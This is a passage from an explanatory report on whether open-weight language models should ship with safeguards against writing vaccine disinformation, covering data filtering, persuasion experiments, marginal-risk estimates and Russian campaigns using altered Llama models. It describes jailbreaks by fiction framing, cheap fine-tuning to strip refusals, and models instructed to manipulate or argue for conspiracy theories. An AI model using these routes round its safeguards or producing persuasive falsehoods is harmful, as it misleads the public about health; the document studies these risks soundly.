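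The 50 cases covered only 14 claims, one for each medical specialty. Some of these, such as the claim that coffee is bad for the heart, have no settled answer, so not everything the researchers counted was strictly disinformation. When asked directly, V3 complied in 14 cases and R1 in 12, fewer than the Copilot model's 19. But when the researchers said the text was for fiction, the DeepSeek models complied in all the remaining cases except one.

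None of these audits tested downloaded weights. The 47% for Meta AI measures Llama 4 together with any filters and instructions Meta adds on its platform, and the DeepSeek figures come from the company's own chat service. A downloaded copy lacks any additions made by the platform, and its owner can alter the weights. The audits therefore can't show how much of the resistance came from the weights, or how hard that part would be to remove.

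According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), judging the worst that an open-weight model could do requires altering it as a malicious user might. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

### Why filtering the training data works better for weapons

Filtering the training data has held up better than any other safeguard against people who alter the weights, but mainly for specialised knowledge. The developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns about it, leaving no hidden ability for someone who downloads it to uncover.

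O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology that could be relevant to weapons out of a model's training data. A program flagged every document that contained at least two relevant technical terms, and a classifier selected which of these to drop. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining text. These models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on the weapons-related questions. The filtering also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what refusals and similar measures could withstand. But the models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt.

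*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly selective effect in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made these models worse at predicting viral proteins and no worse at predicting others. The category is well defined, so the researchers could remove it cleanly. (They still describe robust safeguards for open-weight models in general as an unsolved problem.)

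Vaccine disinformation is harder to remove because it requires little special knowledge. To invent a study for Shawn Oakley, ChatGPT needed a journal's name, a plausible figure and the usual phrasing of a trial report, all of which a model can learn from accurate articles. Much weaker models were fluent enough for this kind of writing. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes earlier work in which Kreps and colleagues gave a sentence from a New York Times story to versions of GPT-2, some with only a few hundred million weights, and got back credible-sounding news articles.

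O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. They offer this hypothesis to explain why other teams that filtered out toxic and harmful text sometimes ended up with models that were easier to manipulate. They didn't test vaccine disinformation, but it looks much more like a propensity than like weapons knowledge. Casper and colleagues reach a similar view of the research, and add that filtering has not produced durable safeguards for narrow scientific topics either, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to remove only the material on vaccines and autism.

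A developer could instead filter medicine out of the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* as a stand-in for removing more dangerous knowledge, deleting individual words and phrases as well as whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its answers to commonly searched health questions were ten times less likely to be correct and four times less likely to be coherent. Its performance on other subjects hardly changed.

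Such a model would presumably be bad at writing vaccine disinformation and just as bad at explaining the evidence for a vaccine. A model for scientists, such as Galactica, would lose much of its purpose.

Filtering by viewpoint would be more selective, since the developer could keep the medical literature and drop articles that argue against vaccines. *Position* (2026), a paper warning that safety methods can also serve censors, notes that classifiers can remove abstract concepts and viewpoints, although this takes more sophistication than removing particular facts. The training data would still contain the false claims in articles that rebut them, unless the developer dropped those articles too. The objection about who decides what is false also applies here.

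The owner could also retrain the model on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues hope that a shortage of good data will hinder anyone who tries to restore weapons knowledge, and note that the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. But a campaigner could collect anti-vaccine articles from the web for almost no money and retrain a model on them.

### The argument from removability

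These findings suggest a defence for a developer who leaves safeguards out:

1. Anyone who has the weights can alter them, and the software around them, without the developer's knowledge.
2. Any safeguard that would keep an open-weight model from writing scientific disinformation can therefore be removed at little cost.
3. The people who would do serious harm with the model are willing to remove the safeguard, or to use a copy from which somebody else has removed it.
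4. So a release with safeguards leads to as much harm as a release without them, and leaving them out changes nothing.

The first step is true of any open-weight model, and the evidence for the second is strong. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update on technical safeguards, also found many open-weight models that people had fine-tuned to disable safeguards or carry out harmful tasks, and described the methods for reducing such risks as immature. According to Casper and colleagues, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a model that resists thousands of steps of further training. A funded disinformation campaign could easily afford that.

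The third step is weaker. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, though highly motivated users remain a concern. Spreading a falsehood about vaccines takes less commitment than building a weapon, so casual users could matter more for disinformation. Someone who wants a fake study just to win an argument in a parents' group, for example, might give up if the model refused.

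This person could download a copy that somebody else has altered, but they would have to know that such copies exist and look for one. A bigger problem for safeguards is that refusals often fail even when nobody has altered the weights. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek's models declined about three quarters of direct requests but complied almost every time when the request was for fiction. Refusals like these stop only people who give up after one attempt. The results for ChatGPT and Claude suggest that developers can do considerably better, although some of that resistance may come from filters that a download would not include.

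The argument also leaves out people who use an open-weight model on someone else's computer. They can't alter the weights, so any safeguards the developer trained into the model remain unless the host removes them. For example, Llama 2 on HuggingChat refused to write false posts about vaccines and autism but wrote false posts about sunscreen. The site therefore apparently had no effective filter for health claims in general, and the refusals probably came from Meta's training. Without that training, HuggingChat's users could probably have obtained the vaccine posts just by asking. Hosts can add their own filters, but this case suggests that developers shouldn't count on it.

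Organisations that hold the weights often don't want to remove the safeguards. Yang and colleagues report that more than 820 Chinese hospitals had deployed DeepSeek by May 2025. Unless a hospital changes the model, its doctors and patients get the default behaviour. A default that made the model less likely to invent references would help them. But it would mostly prevent honest errors, so hospital use is a stronger argument for safeguards in general than for safeguards against propagandists.

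A safeguard that stops few people may still be worth having if it adds little to the expense of building a model. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training, and developers routinely train refusals into models when they turn them into assistants. Galactica was a base model, so refusals would have required an extra round of training, but the expense would have been small for a company of Meta's size. Wrongly refusing honest users' requests may be a bigger drawback, and a defender of the release could reasonably give that as a reason for leaving refusals out, though it is a separate argument from the one that safeguards can be removed.

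If the argument succeeds, and no safeguard in Galactica's weights would have made any difference, then Meta did no harm by leaving safeguards out, but this doesn't justify publishing the weights. If a model could do serious damage and no safeguard would hold, the developer should keep it private. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* allows that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards. A developer who argues that safeguards can be removed is conceding that it cannot protect the model, so it needs separate reasons to think that an unprotected model would do little harm, or enough good to outweigh the harm.

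## Whether machine-written falsehoods change beliefs about vaccines

A developer might defend releasing a model without safeguards by arguing that the falsehoods it writes would hardly affect anyone. Whether that is true depends on the kind of effect. A false text can seem credible to readers, change what they believe, or change what they do. One reader of ChatGPT's invented study of the Covid-19 vaccine might find it credible but not change their beliefs, because they already distrusted the vaccine. Another might start to doubt the vaccine but still get it because their employer requires it.

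Researchers usually measure only one or two of these. Many vaccine studies measure intentions, meaning what people say they will do, but not behaviour. Intentions are closer to behaviour than beliefs are.

The audits that counted how often chatbots would write health disinformation measured only the text, as do most tests of accurate answers. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* (Reis, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2025 test in which three chatbots were given each of 11 vaccine myths twice, once as a question and once with the claim that experts agreed with the myth. Two medical experts judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth. Reis and colleagues, who work for Pfizer, note that they didn't test whether such answers change beliefs or behaviour.

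### Whether readers spot the falsehood

*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) reports an early experiment on the credibility of machine-written health falsehoods. It compared real tweets with tweets by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The tweets covered 11 topics, including vaccine safety, vaccines and autism, and homeopathy for cancer. The researchers asked 697 people whether each tweet was true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written it. Respondents recognised 92% of the false tweets by people as false, and 89% of those by GPT-3. On average, they did no better than chance at telling human tweets from GPT-3's.

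Respondents in Spitale and colleagues' study judged GPT-3's false tweets to be true about 11% of the time, and false tweets by people about 8% of the time. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is small, and GPT-3 had a much bigger advantage when it wrote accurate tweets (respondents recognised 84% of these as true, against 72% for people's). Respondents also knew they were taking a quiz about disinformation, so they were probably more suspicious than someone scrolling through a feed. The researchers found the human tweets by searching Twitter, and a professional propagandist might have written better ones. They did not measure what respondents believed about vaccines before or after the quiz.

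In other early studies, people rated texts. *Vaccine communication*, a review of the field, describes one by Karinshak and colleagues in which participants rated selected pro-vaccine messages written by GPT-3 as more effective than messages from the CDC. Such ratings are readers' guesses about how persuasive a text is, and they can be wrong.

### Opinions and conversation

To find out whether a text changes beliefs, researchers have to ask people what they think before and after reading it, and compare their answers with those of a control group. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again.

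Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) more than its written message did, so the message alone moved opinion about 7 points. With the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The larger effect of conversation means that false articles and posts, which the audits asked chatbots to write, are probably less persuasive than a chatbot that answers a worried parent's questions one by one.

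The results for small open-weight models are the most relevant to the release decision. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, only to hold a conversation. It moved opinions by about 6 points. They then added a second model, trained to predict which reply would be most persuasive. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. This raised the effect to about 9 points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on the largest closed models.

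The model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations with people who reported their opinions. A small anti-vaccine group would have trouble collecting similar data. The easier method, fine-tuning Llama on conversations that had already been persuasive, made no clear difference. But the group could still get the first 6 points with only a small model and a prompt.

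### How much depends on lying

The most persuasive conversations in this study were full of factual claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, and worked better than storytelling or moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Fact-checking suggested that 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose.

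Hackenburg and colleagues also told a larger Llama model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This is only weak evidence that fabrication is unnecessary for persuasion, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 percentage points. The participants were also discussing political policies, where there are usually real facts to cite on either side, whereas someone arguing that a vaccine causes autism has far fewer to cite.

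Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to this one in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a model. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. According to their fact-checks, about nine in ten of the theories were false.

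In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed by further training, as someone might do with a downloaded model. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference could be due to chance, so on average the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Large changes were more common in the direction of the truth, however. Belief shifted by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory and in 7% of those who heard the case for it.

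The second experiment used GPT-4o with its ordinary safeguards, and belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points, which was not clearly less than in the first experiment. In the third, the researchers instructed the same model to use only accurate arguments. Belief then rose by only 4.6 points, while arguing against the theory worked about as well as before. The rise was smaller partly because the model sometimes looked for true facts in favour of a theory and ended up arguing against it. But even when it argued for the theory, it persuaded people considerably less than it had without the instruction.

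This gives some support to aiming safeguards at fabrication, since false claims seem to account for much of the effect when the conclusion is false. But such safeguards would be limited, because the remaining 4.6 points came mostly from true statements that the model had selected and arranged to mislead, which the researchers call paltering. The CDC used the same technique when it took one alarming figure from a reassuring Danish study. A propagandist with a downloaded model could also leave out the instruction about accuracy.

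A model whose claims are more often false isn't always more persuasive. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. The fact-checkers judged 41% of Claude's claims false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

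Costello and colleagues also found that correcting the false claims could reverse the effect, which makes the results less alarming. They used another conversation with the model to correct the claims straight after each misleading one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to below where it had started. But a disinformation campaign would not send a correction, and a parent who sees one weeks later may pay less attention than a participant who has just learned that a researcher misled them.

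The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share of people who said they would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, that share rose by only about 9 points each with Claude and Grok, which could be chance, and showed no clear change with Gemini. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they say in public, where sharing something false can damage their reputation. The researchers used mock posts because they could not ethically get people to spread conspiracy theories. If the pattern holds for real posts, people misled by a model will be less likely to spread the falsehood than to believe it, so a campaign would have to reach more of its audience directly.

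The theories ranged from chemtrails to the claim that the 11 September attacks were an inside job, so the experiments provide little evidence about vaccines in particular. Firm believers and firm sceptics did not take part. Their absence matters less for vaccines, though, because in KFF's polling most American adults were uncertain about the claimed link between MMR and autism.

### From belief to action

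Two studies from 2026 provide strong evidence that language models can change what people do as well as what they say in surveys. Earlier experiments on AI persuasion had measured opinions almost exclusively. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, using their own names and email addresses. The study involved 14,779 British adults, and the conversations took about seven minutes. In one experiment, people who had talked to a model about the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked to one about something neutral. In the other, which used different persuasion strategies, the difference was 19.7 points.

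In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm to persuade people to give away part of a £1 bonus. People who talked to Claude gave about 15 pence more than people who talked to the canvassers.

The petition study also shows that a change in belief is a poor guide to a change in behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much an approach changed opinions and how many extra signatures it produced. Packing the conversation with facts about the issue was the best way to change opinions and the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If the same pattern holds for vaccination, a campaign might have its largest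 effect on behaviour among parents who already have doubts, by giving them a reason to cancel an appointment they would otherwise have kept. The researchers warn that signing and donating require little of people, and that vaccination, where more is at stake, might be different.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), measured belief and behaviour separately on health, finance and public policy. Its 10,101 participants were in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and, in one condition, instructions to use manipulative tactics. The control group turned over cards with information that favoured the same side. On health, people targeted for manipulation by the model reversed their beliefs more often than people who had only seen the cards, but they were not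 clearly more likely to act on their beliefs. Because the cards were also one-sided, this shows only that the model did not clearly change behaviour more than ordinary slanted text did, not that it had no effect.

### Vaccination itself

Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers can't defensibly cause real harm to participants. This largely rules out the most informative experiment, having a model try to talk parents out of vaccinating their children, then counting how many children get vaccinated. The nearest substitute is a trial in which the model argues for a vaccine.

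Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) ran the study reported in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* in spring 2025, and *JAMA Network Open* published it in June 2026, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots boost parents’ willingness to vaccinate kids against HPV*. The HPV vaccine protects against a virus that causes cervical and some other cancers. The researchers recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose child was eligible for the vaccine but, as far as they knew, had not had it. On average, the parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

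The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group received nothing, one read government leaflets for at least three minutes, and two talked for at least three minutes to GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. The chatbot wrote in its usual style to one of these two groups and kept its replies short and informal with the other.

The table shows how much each approach raised parents' intentions compared with receiving nothing. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the parents' answers varied after the researchers adjusted for their original intentions.

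| What parents received | Effect straight afterwards | Still clearly above no message after 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Government leaflet | 0.53 | Yes (0.17) |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | No |
| Chatbot, short replies | 0.33 | No |

None of the three raised the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated. Parents found the usual chatbot more empathetic than the leaflets and spent over a minute longer with it, but these differences did not indicate a lasting effect.

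This result gives some support to the case for open release. If a capable model with a personal approach did no better than a government leaflet at promoting a vaccine, a model used to argue against one might do no better than existing anti-vaccine pages. That is plausible for people's intentions to vaccinate, although the model in this trial was used to help people and presumably kept to the truth.

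The result for actual vaccinations applies less well to a chatbot that argues against vaccines. To get a child vaccinated, a parent has to book an appointment and take the child there, and Sehgal and colleagues suggest that such obstacles, together with the short follow-up, help explain why intentions did not turn into vaccinations. A parent who decides against a vaccine doesn't have to do anything, so the same obstacles would help a chatbot arguing against vaccination. The trial was also too small to rule out modest effects on vaccination. The researchers had recruited fewer parents than planned, and by the last survey only 82 children across all four groups had received the vaccine.

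Chatbots did better in other trials. Sehgal and colleagues describe an American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a CDC brochure did, though parents spent much longer with the chatbot and answered the questions about their intentions in the same session. In a Chinese trial based in schools, parents who could consult a chatbot whenever they liked for two weeks were substantially more likely to book or obtain the vaccine than parents who received nothing. Three minutes with a chatbot may be too little. That matters for disinformation, because a health website's chatbot that has hidden instructions to mislead could be available to a parent for months.

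### Effect per reader and number of readers

Studies of human-written falsehoods show how effects measured in a laboratory relate to harm in a population. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, summarises several. In a 2021 randomised trial by Loomba and colleagues, people in Britain and the United States saw five social media posts with misinformation about the Covid-19 vaccine. The number who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated fell slightly in both countries. In another experiment, false information slightly reduced intentions to vaccinate but left other intentions unchanged. The statement concludes that the average effect on intentions is small.

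A falsehood with a small average effect can still matter if enough people read it. Suppose a post lowers each reader's chance of getting vaccinated by one percentage point. If 10,000 people read it, about 100 fewer will get the vaccine. A post with a tenth of that effect and 10 million readers would prevent about 10,000 vaccinations.

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how vaccine-related links on Facebook affected people's intention to get the Covid-19 vaccine. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they showed headlines from 130 vaccine stories to thousands of people and measured how each one changed the participants' intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related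 links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of the 2021 vaccine rollout, then multiplied each prediction by the number of people who had viewed the link.

Falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged reduced intentions to get vaccinated the most per view, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. Unflagged sceptical content reduced intentions 46 times as much in total. The most-viewed link was an article from a respected news outlet about a doctor who had died two weeks after vaccination. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged falsehoods together. The headline implied that the vaccine was to blame, and most people on social media probably didn't read the article, which said that the cause of death was uncertain.

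Judging by these figures, a lack of readers limited the harm from outright falsehoods more than the quality of the writing did. If so, a model that only makes such falsehoods cheaper to produce or more fluent leaves the more important limit in place. A model could still do damage by producing misleading headlines that contain nothing false, like those fact-checkers didn't flag, although whoever wrote them would need an audience to match that news outlet's. Allen and colleagues measured intentions and predicted most of the effects, so the totals are estimates. Flagging may also have reduced the audience for the flagged falsehoods, in which case the figures are a weaker guide to what would happen on a platform that didn't check.

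### A campaign outside the laboratory

Conversation has a larger effect per person than a written message, but it is harder to get people to take part. Even in the HPV trial, where the researchers paid the parents, 72 people in the two chatbot groups started the session but left before giving their final answer, compared with 20 in the other two groups, which were the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in both of their persuasion studies that people may not hold long conversations with a persuasive model unless somebody pays them. A campaign that posts text on social media avoids this problem, but it has a smaller effect per person, and its readers will also see posts that contradict it.

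In other respects, the experiments may underestimate what a campaign could do. They usually measure the effect of one short exposure, but a campaign can repeat its message for months. They also report averages, though some people are much easier for a model to persuade than others. Across all four experiments by Costello and colleagues, the difference in belief between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it was about 39 points for the most easily persuaded quarter of participants and under 18 for the least easily persuaded quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, and their trust in AI tended to rise after a conversation that had misled them. A campaign could also succeed without convincing anyone of a particular falsehood if it left parents unsure enough to delay vaccinating their children.

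The experiments show that false text from a model can change minds, so a developer can't claim otherwise. They don't show that releasing an open-weight model would lower vaccination rates, because none of them checked the vaccination records of people who had read machine-written falsehoods. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a review from October 2026, cites a tourism study as evidence that a chatbot's errors affect decisions. In that study, ChatGPT gave people incorrect travel information, which changed their opinion of a destination and their plans to go there.

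There is some evidence from outside the laboratory on falsehoods in general. The psychologists' consensus statement describes a study from early 2021 in which the amount of vaccine misinformation that Twitter users in an American county shared predicted changes in vaccine hesitancy there two to six days later. The posts may have caused these changes, but a frightening news story could have produced both. To test a machine-written campaign this way, researchers would also have to know which posts came from a model, and the respondents in Spitale's experiment could not tell.

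## The added risk of an open model, and the baseline it is measured against

People spread falsehoods about vaccines long before language models existed. A developer can therefore accept that its model writes persuasive falsehoods and still argue that releasing it made little difference. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and models pose. To estimate it, an analyst has to choose a baseline to compare the release with, such as the world as it is, a world with only closed models, or a more limited release of the same model.

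Kapoor and colleagues divide the estimate into six steps, which they adapted from computer security:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences and how well they work.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk despite these defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
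6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They worked through all six for fake sexual images of real people and concluded in early 2024 that open models added considerably to the risk. Open image models let people with no particular skill make fakes that had previously taken some practice with Photoshop. But almost anyone can write a lie about a vaccine, so to increase the risk, an open language model has to add something else, such as volume or a way around the controls on closed models.

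### Who would misuse the model, and what they can do already

"Vaccine disinformation" is too vague to count as a threat in the first step. A state agency could use a model to fill hundreds of fake news sites, and a supplement seller could use one to run a chatbot on a health website. A parent with a grudge against a clinic might only want a convincing fake study to post in a local group. The agency can already pay writers, so it gains less from the model than the parent does, but it has far more readers.

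The existing risk is large, and people can misread data and spread false claims without a language model. CEDMO's *Measles threat downplayed in posts misrepresenting vaccine safety* (2026), a fact-check from the news agency AFP, describes posts claiming that the MMR vaccine is linked to more deaths than measles itself. Experts say the claim misinterprets official American data.

States also ran large campaigns without language models. At its height around the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people to publish almost 1,000 pieces of content a week and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. By the end of 2021, Twitter had linked Serbia and Saudi Arabia to about 17 million inauthentic tweets each, though simple automation produced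 some of these.

Social media platforms already remove networks of fake accounts, and fact-checkers flag false posts. Platforms can detect these networks by looking for accounts that behave alike, whether a person or a model wrote the posts. The developer of a closed model can also ban customers who misuse it. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that this makes closed models safe, and audits support this warning, since several closed chatbots wrote health disinformation on request.

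### What a model saves a propagandist

The one disinformation study that Kapoor and colleagues rated, Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), estimates what it costs a propagandist to produce short social media posts. According to press reports on Russian operations, writers earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and wrote between 5 and 25 posts an hour, which Musser converts into an average of 44 cents a post. The computing for a machine-written post costs between 0.06 and 2.4 cents, but in most campaigns a person still has to check what the model writes.

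Suppose a writer earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts an hour, so each post costs *w/L*. With a model, the writer instead reviews outputs, *α* times as fast as they could write posts. If each output costs *c* to compute and a fraction *p* of the outputs are usable, a usable post costs (*w/(αL)* + *c*)/*p*. Computing costs little compared with labour, so the model saves money roughly when *α* is greater than 1/*p*. For example, someone who reviews four times as fast as they write breaks even if about one output in four is usable.

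Musser tried 10,000 combinations of plausible values and found that, on average, a model became worth using once about a quarter of its outputs were usable. If three quarters were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save more than $3 million, about two thirds of what it would otherwise spend on writing.

Musser then asked how much of this saving the developer of a closed model could take away by catching and banning propagandists. Each ban might take up half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. With no open model available, very good monitoring could add up to about $3.5 million to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign, at which point hiring writers would be about as cheap. If an open model 90% as good as the closed one were available, the propagandist would switch to it, so monitoring could add less than $250,000.

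This is a useful estimate of how much more risk an open model poses than a closed one, but it applies mainly to the first open model good enough to write propaganda. If propagandists can already download one, releasing another of similar quality hardly weakens monitoring any further.

Kapoor and colleagues judged that Musser had identified the threat and stated the assumptions clearly, but had only partly described the existing risk, because the study counts posts and doesn't measure their effect. They found no analysis of how well existing defences work. On new defences, they credit Musser with comparing the costs of evading monitoring, but note that the study omits what social media platforms could do. They also found no evidence of marginal risk, since a lower cost per post doesn't show that anyone wants more posts or that the posts work. Distributing posts, which the study excludes, probably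 costs more than writing them.

This seems fair, and Musser says openly that the study covers only the production of content. It measures a marginal saving for the propagandist, which is not the same as marginal harm to the public. (Kapoor and colleagues found gaps in six of the seven misuse studies they rated, and stress that the gaps don't make those studies wrong.)

### Production or distribution

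How much this saving matters depends on what limits disinformation campaigns. Gary Marcus wrote in Scientific American that language models reduce the cost of generating disinformation to zero. *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (Marcus, 2022), another version of the essay, says more cautiously that they are "on a path" to doing so. He points out that Russian troll farms spent more than $1 million a month in 2016, whereas anyone could now get a custom-trained model for less than $500,000.

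The two sums cover different expenses. A press report that Musser cites put the Internet Research Agency's 2014 budget at $10 million, about half of which probably went on salaries. Even if a model had done all the writing for free, the agency would still have had to pay the other half. Marcus's claim is closest to the truth for campaigns that need only volume and can post whatever the model produces. Musser's estimated saving of about two thirds is more plausible for campaigns that need quality.

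Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers who developed the six steps, took the opposite view in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written just after LLaMA leaked. They agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of producing lies is not what limits influence operations. On this view, a propagandist who gets text for free still needs an audience. Narayanan and Kapoor thought spam might be similar, because a spammer's main difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for the scam.

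They also pointed out that GPT-J, an open model only slightly less capable than LLaMA, had been available for years, and that they knew of no documented malicious use of such models apart from a research study. They doubted that people were misusing models unnoticed, since students who cheated with ChatGPT and websites that published its errors had quickly made the news. They said they could be wrong, and proposed that people rethink the risk if reports of malicious use were still absent a few months after the leak.

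### What campaigns have done with models

The reports did come, though the first well-studied case involved a closed model. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, examined DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. They then used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a slant, such as opposition to American support for Ukraine.

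After it began using the model, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey of 880 Americans, articles from before and after the change were about equally persuasive, and readers found the site equally credible. So the model increased the volume, as Marcus had predicted, though Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed at the same time.

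However, the operation's biggest successes came from false stories that its operators had carefully crafted, not from volume. There were more than a dozen of these, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one that claimed President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper.

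CopyCop, a Russian network of websites, is the best-documented campaign to have run open-weight models itself. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, counts more than 300 websites that the network set up between January and September 2025, many of them posing as local news outlets. It concludes that the operators very likely ran versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own servers, reportedly with funding from Russian military intelligence.

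The evidence that CopyCop runs its own language models includes notes that a model left in published articles and a login page for self-hosted models. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, showed French television a script for running models locally. The two most likely models are both versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights that somebody had already altered to stop them refusing requests, so CopyCop's operators could simply download them.

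In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) tested this attribution on 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites. Their method assumes that a language model asked to rewrite a text changes machine-written text less than human writing. They had seven models rewrite both the propaganda and articles from the French press. All three suspected Llama models changed the propaganda less than the press articles, but so did two Mistral models, one of them by an even larger margin. The test therefore supports the attribution to Llama but does not rule out other open-weight models.

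They also found fragments of the operators' instructions on 50 of the 84 sites. One article contained a ten-point compliance checklist that the model had filled in, with items on condemning President Macron and speaking well of Putin.

It is less clear what CopyCop gained from using an open model. Dougan complained in January 2025 that no very good models existed for amplifying Russian news, and he wanted to train one without what he saw as Western bias. An open model gave the network more control over the slant and protected it from being banned. But Recorded Future thinks that using local, uncensored models probably held the network back, because they follow instructions less reliably and leave embarrassing mistakes in the text. DC Weekly had managed with GPT-3, so a closed model was at least a possible alternative.

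CopyCop's limited reach supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In 2024 it published over 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that the AI-generated content got only limited amplification on social media. The Internet Research Agency reached 126 million people with about a quarter as much material, though platforms were less watchful then.

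By 2025 CopyCop was getting considerable attention for some of its output, mainly deepfakes and interviews with fake whistleblowers that pro-Russian influencers shared. Of its 35 new sites for American readers, only six had carried the network's own stories or received any mention on social media.

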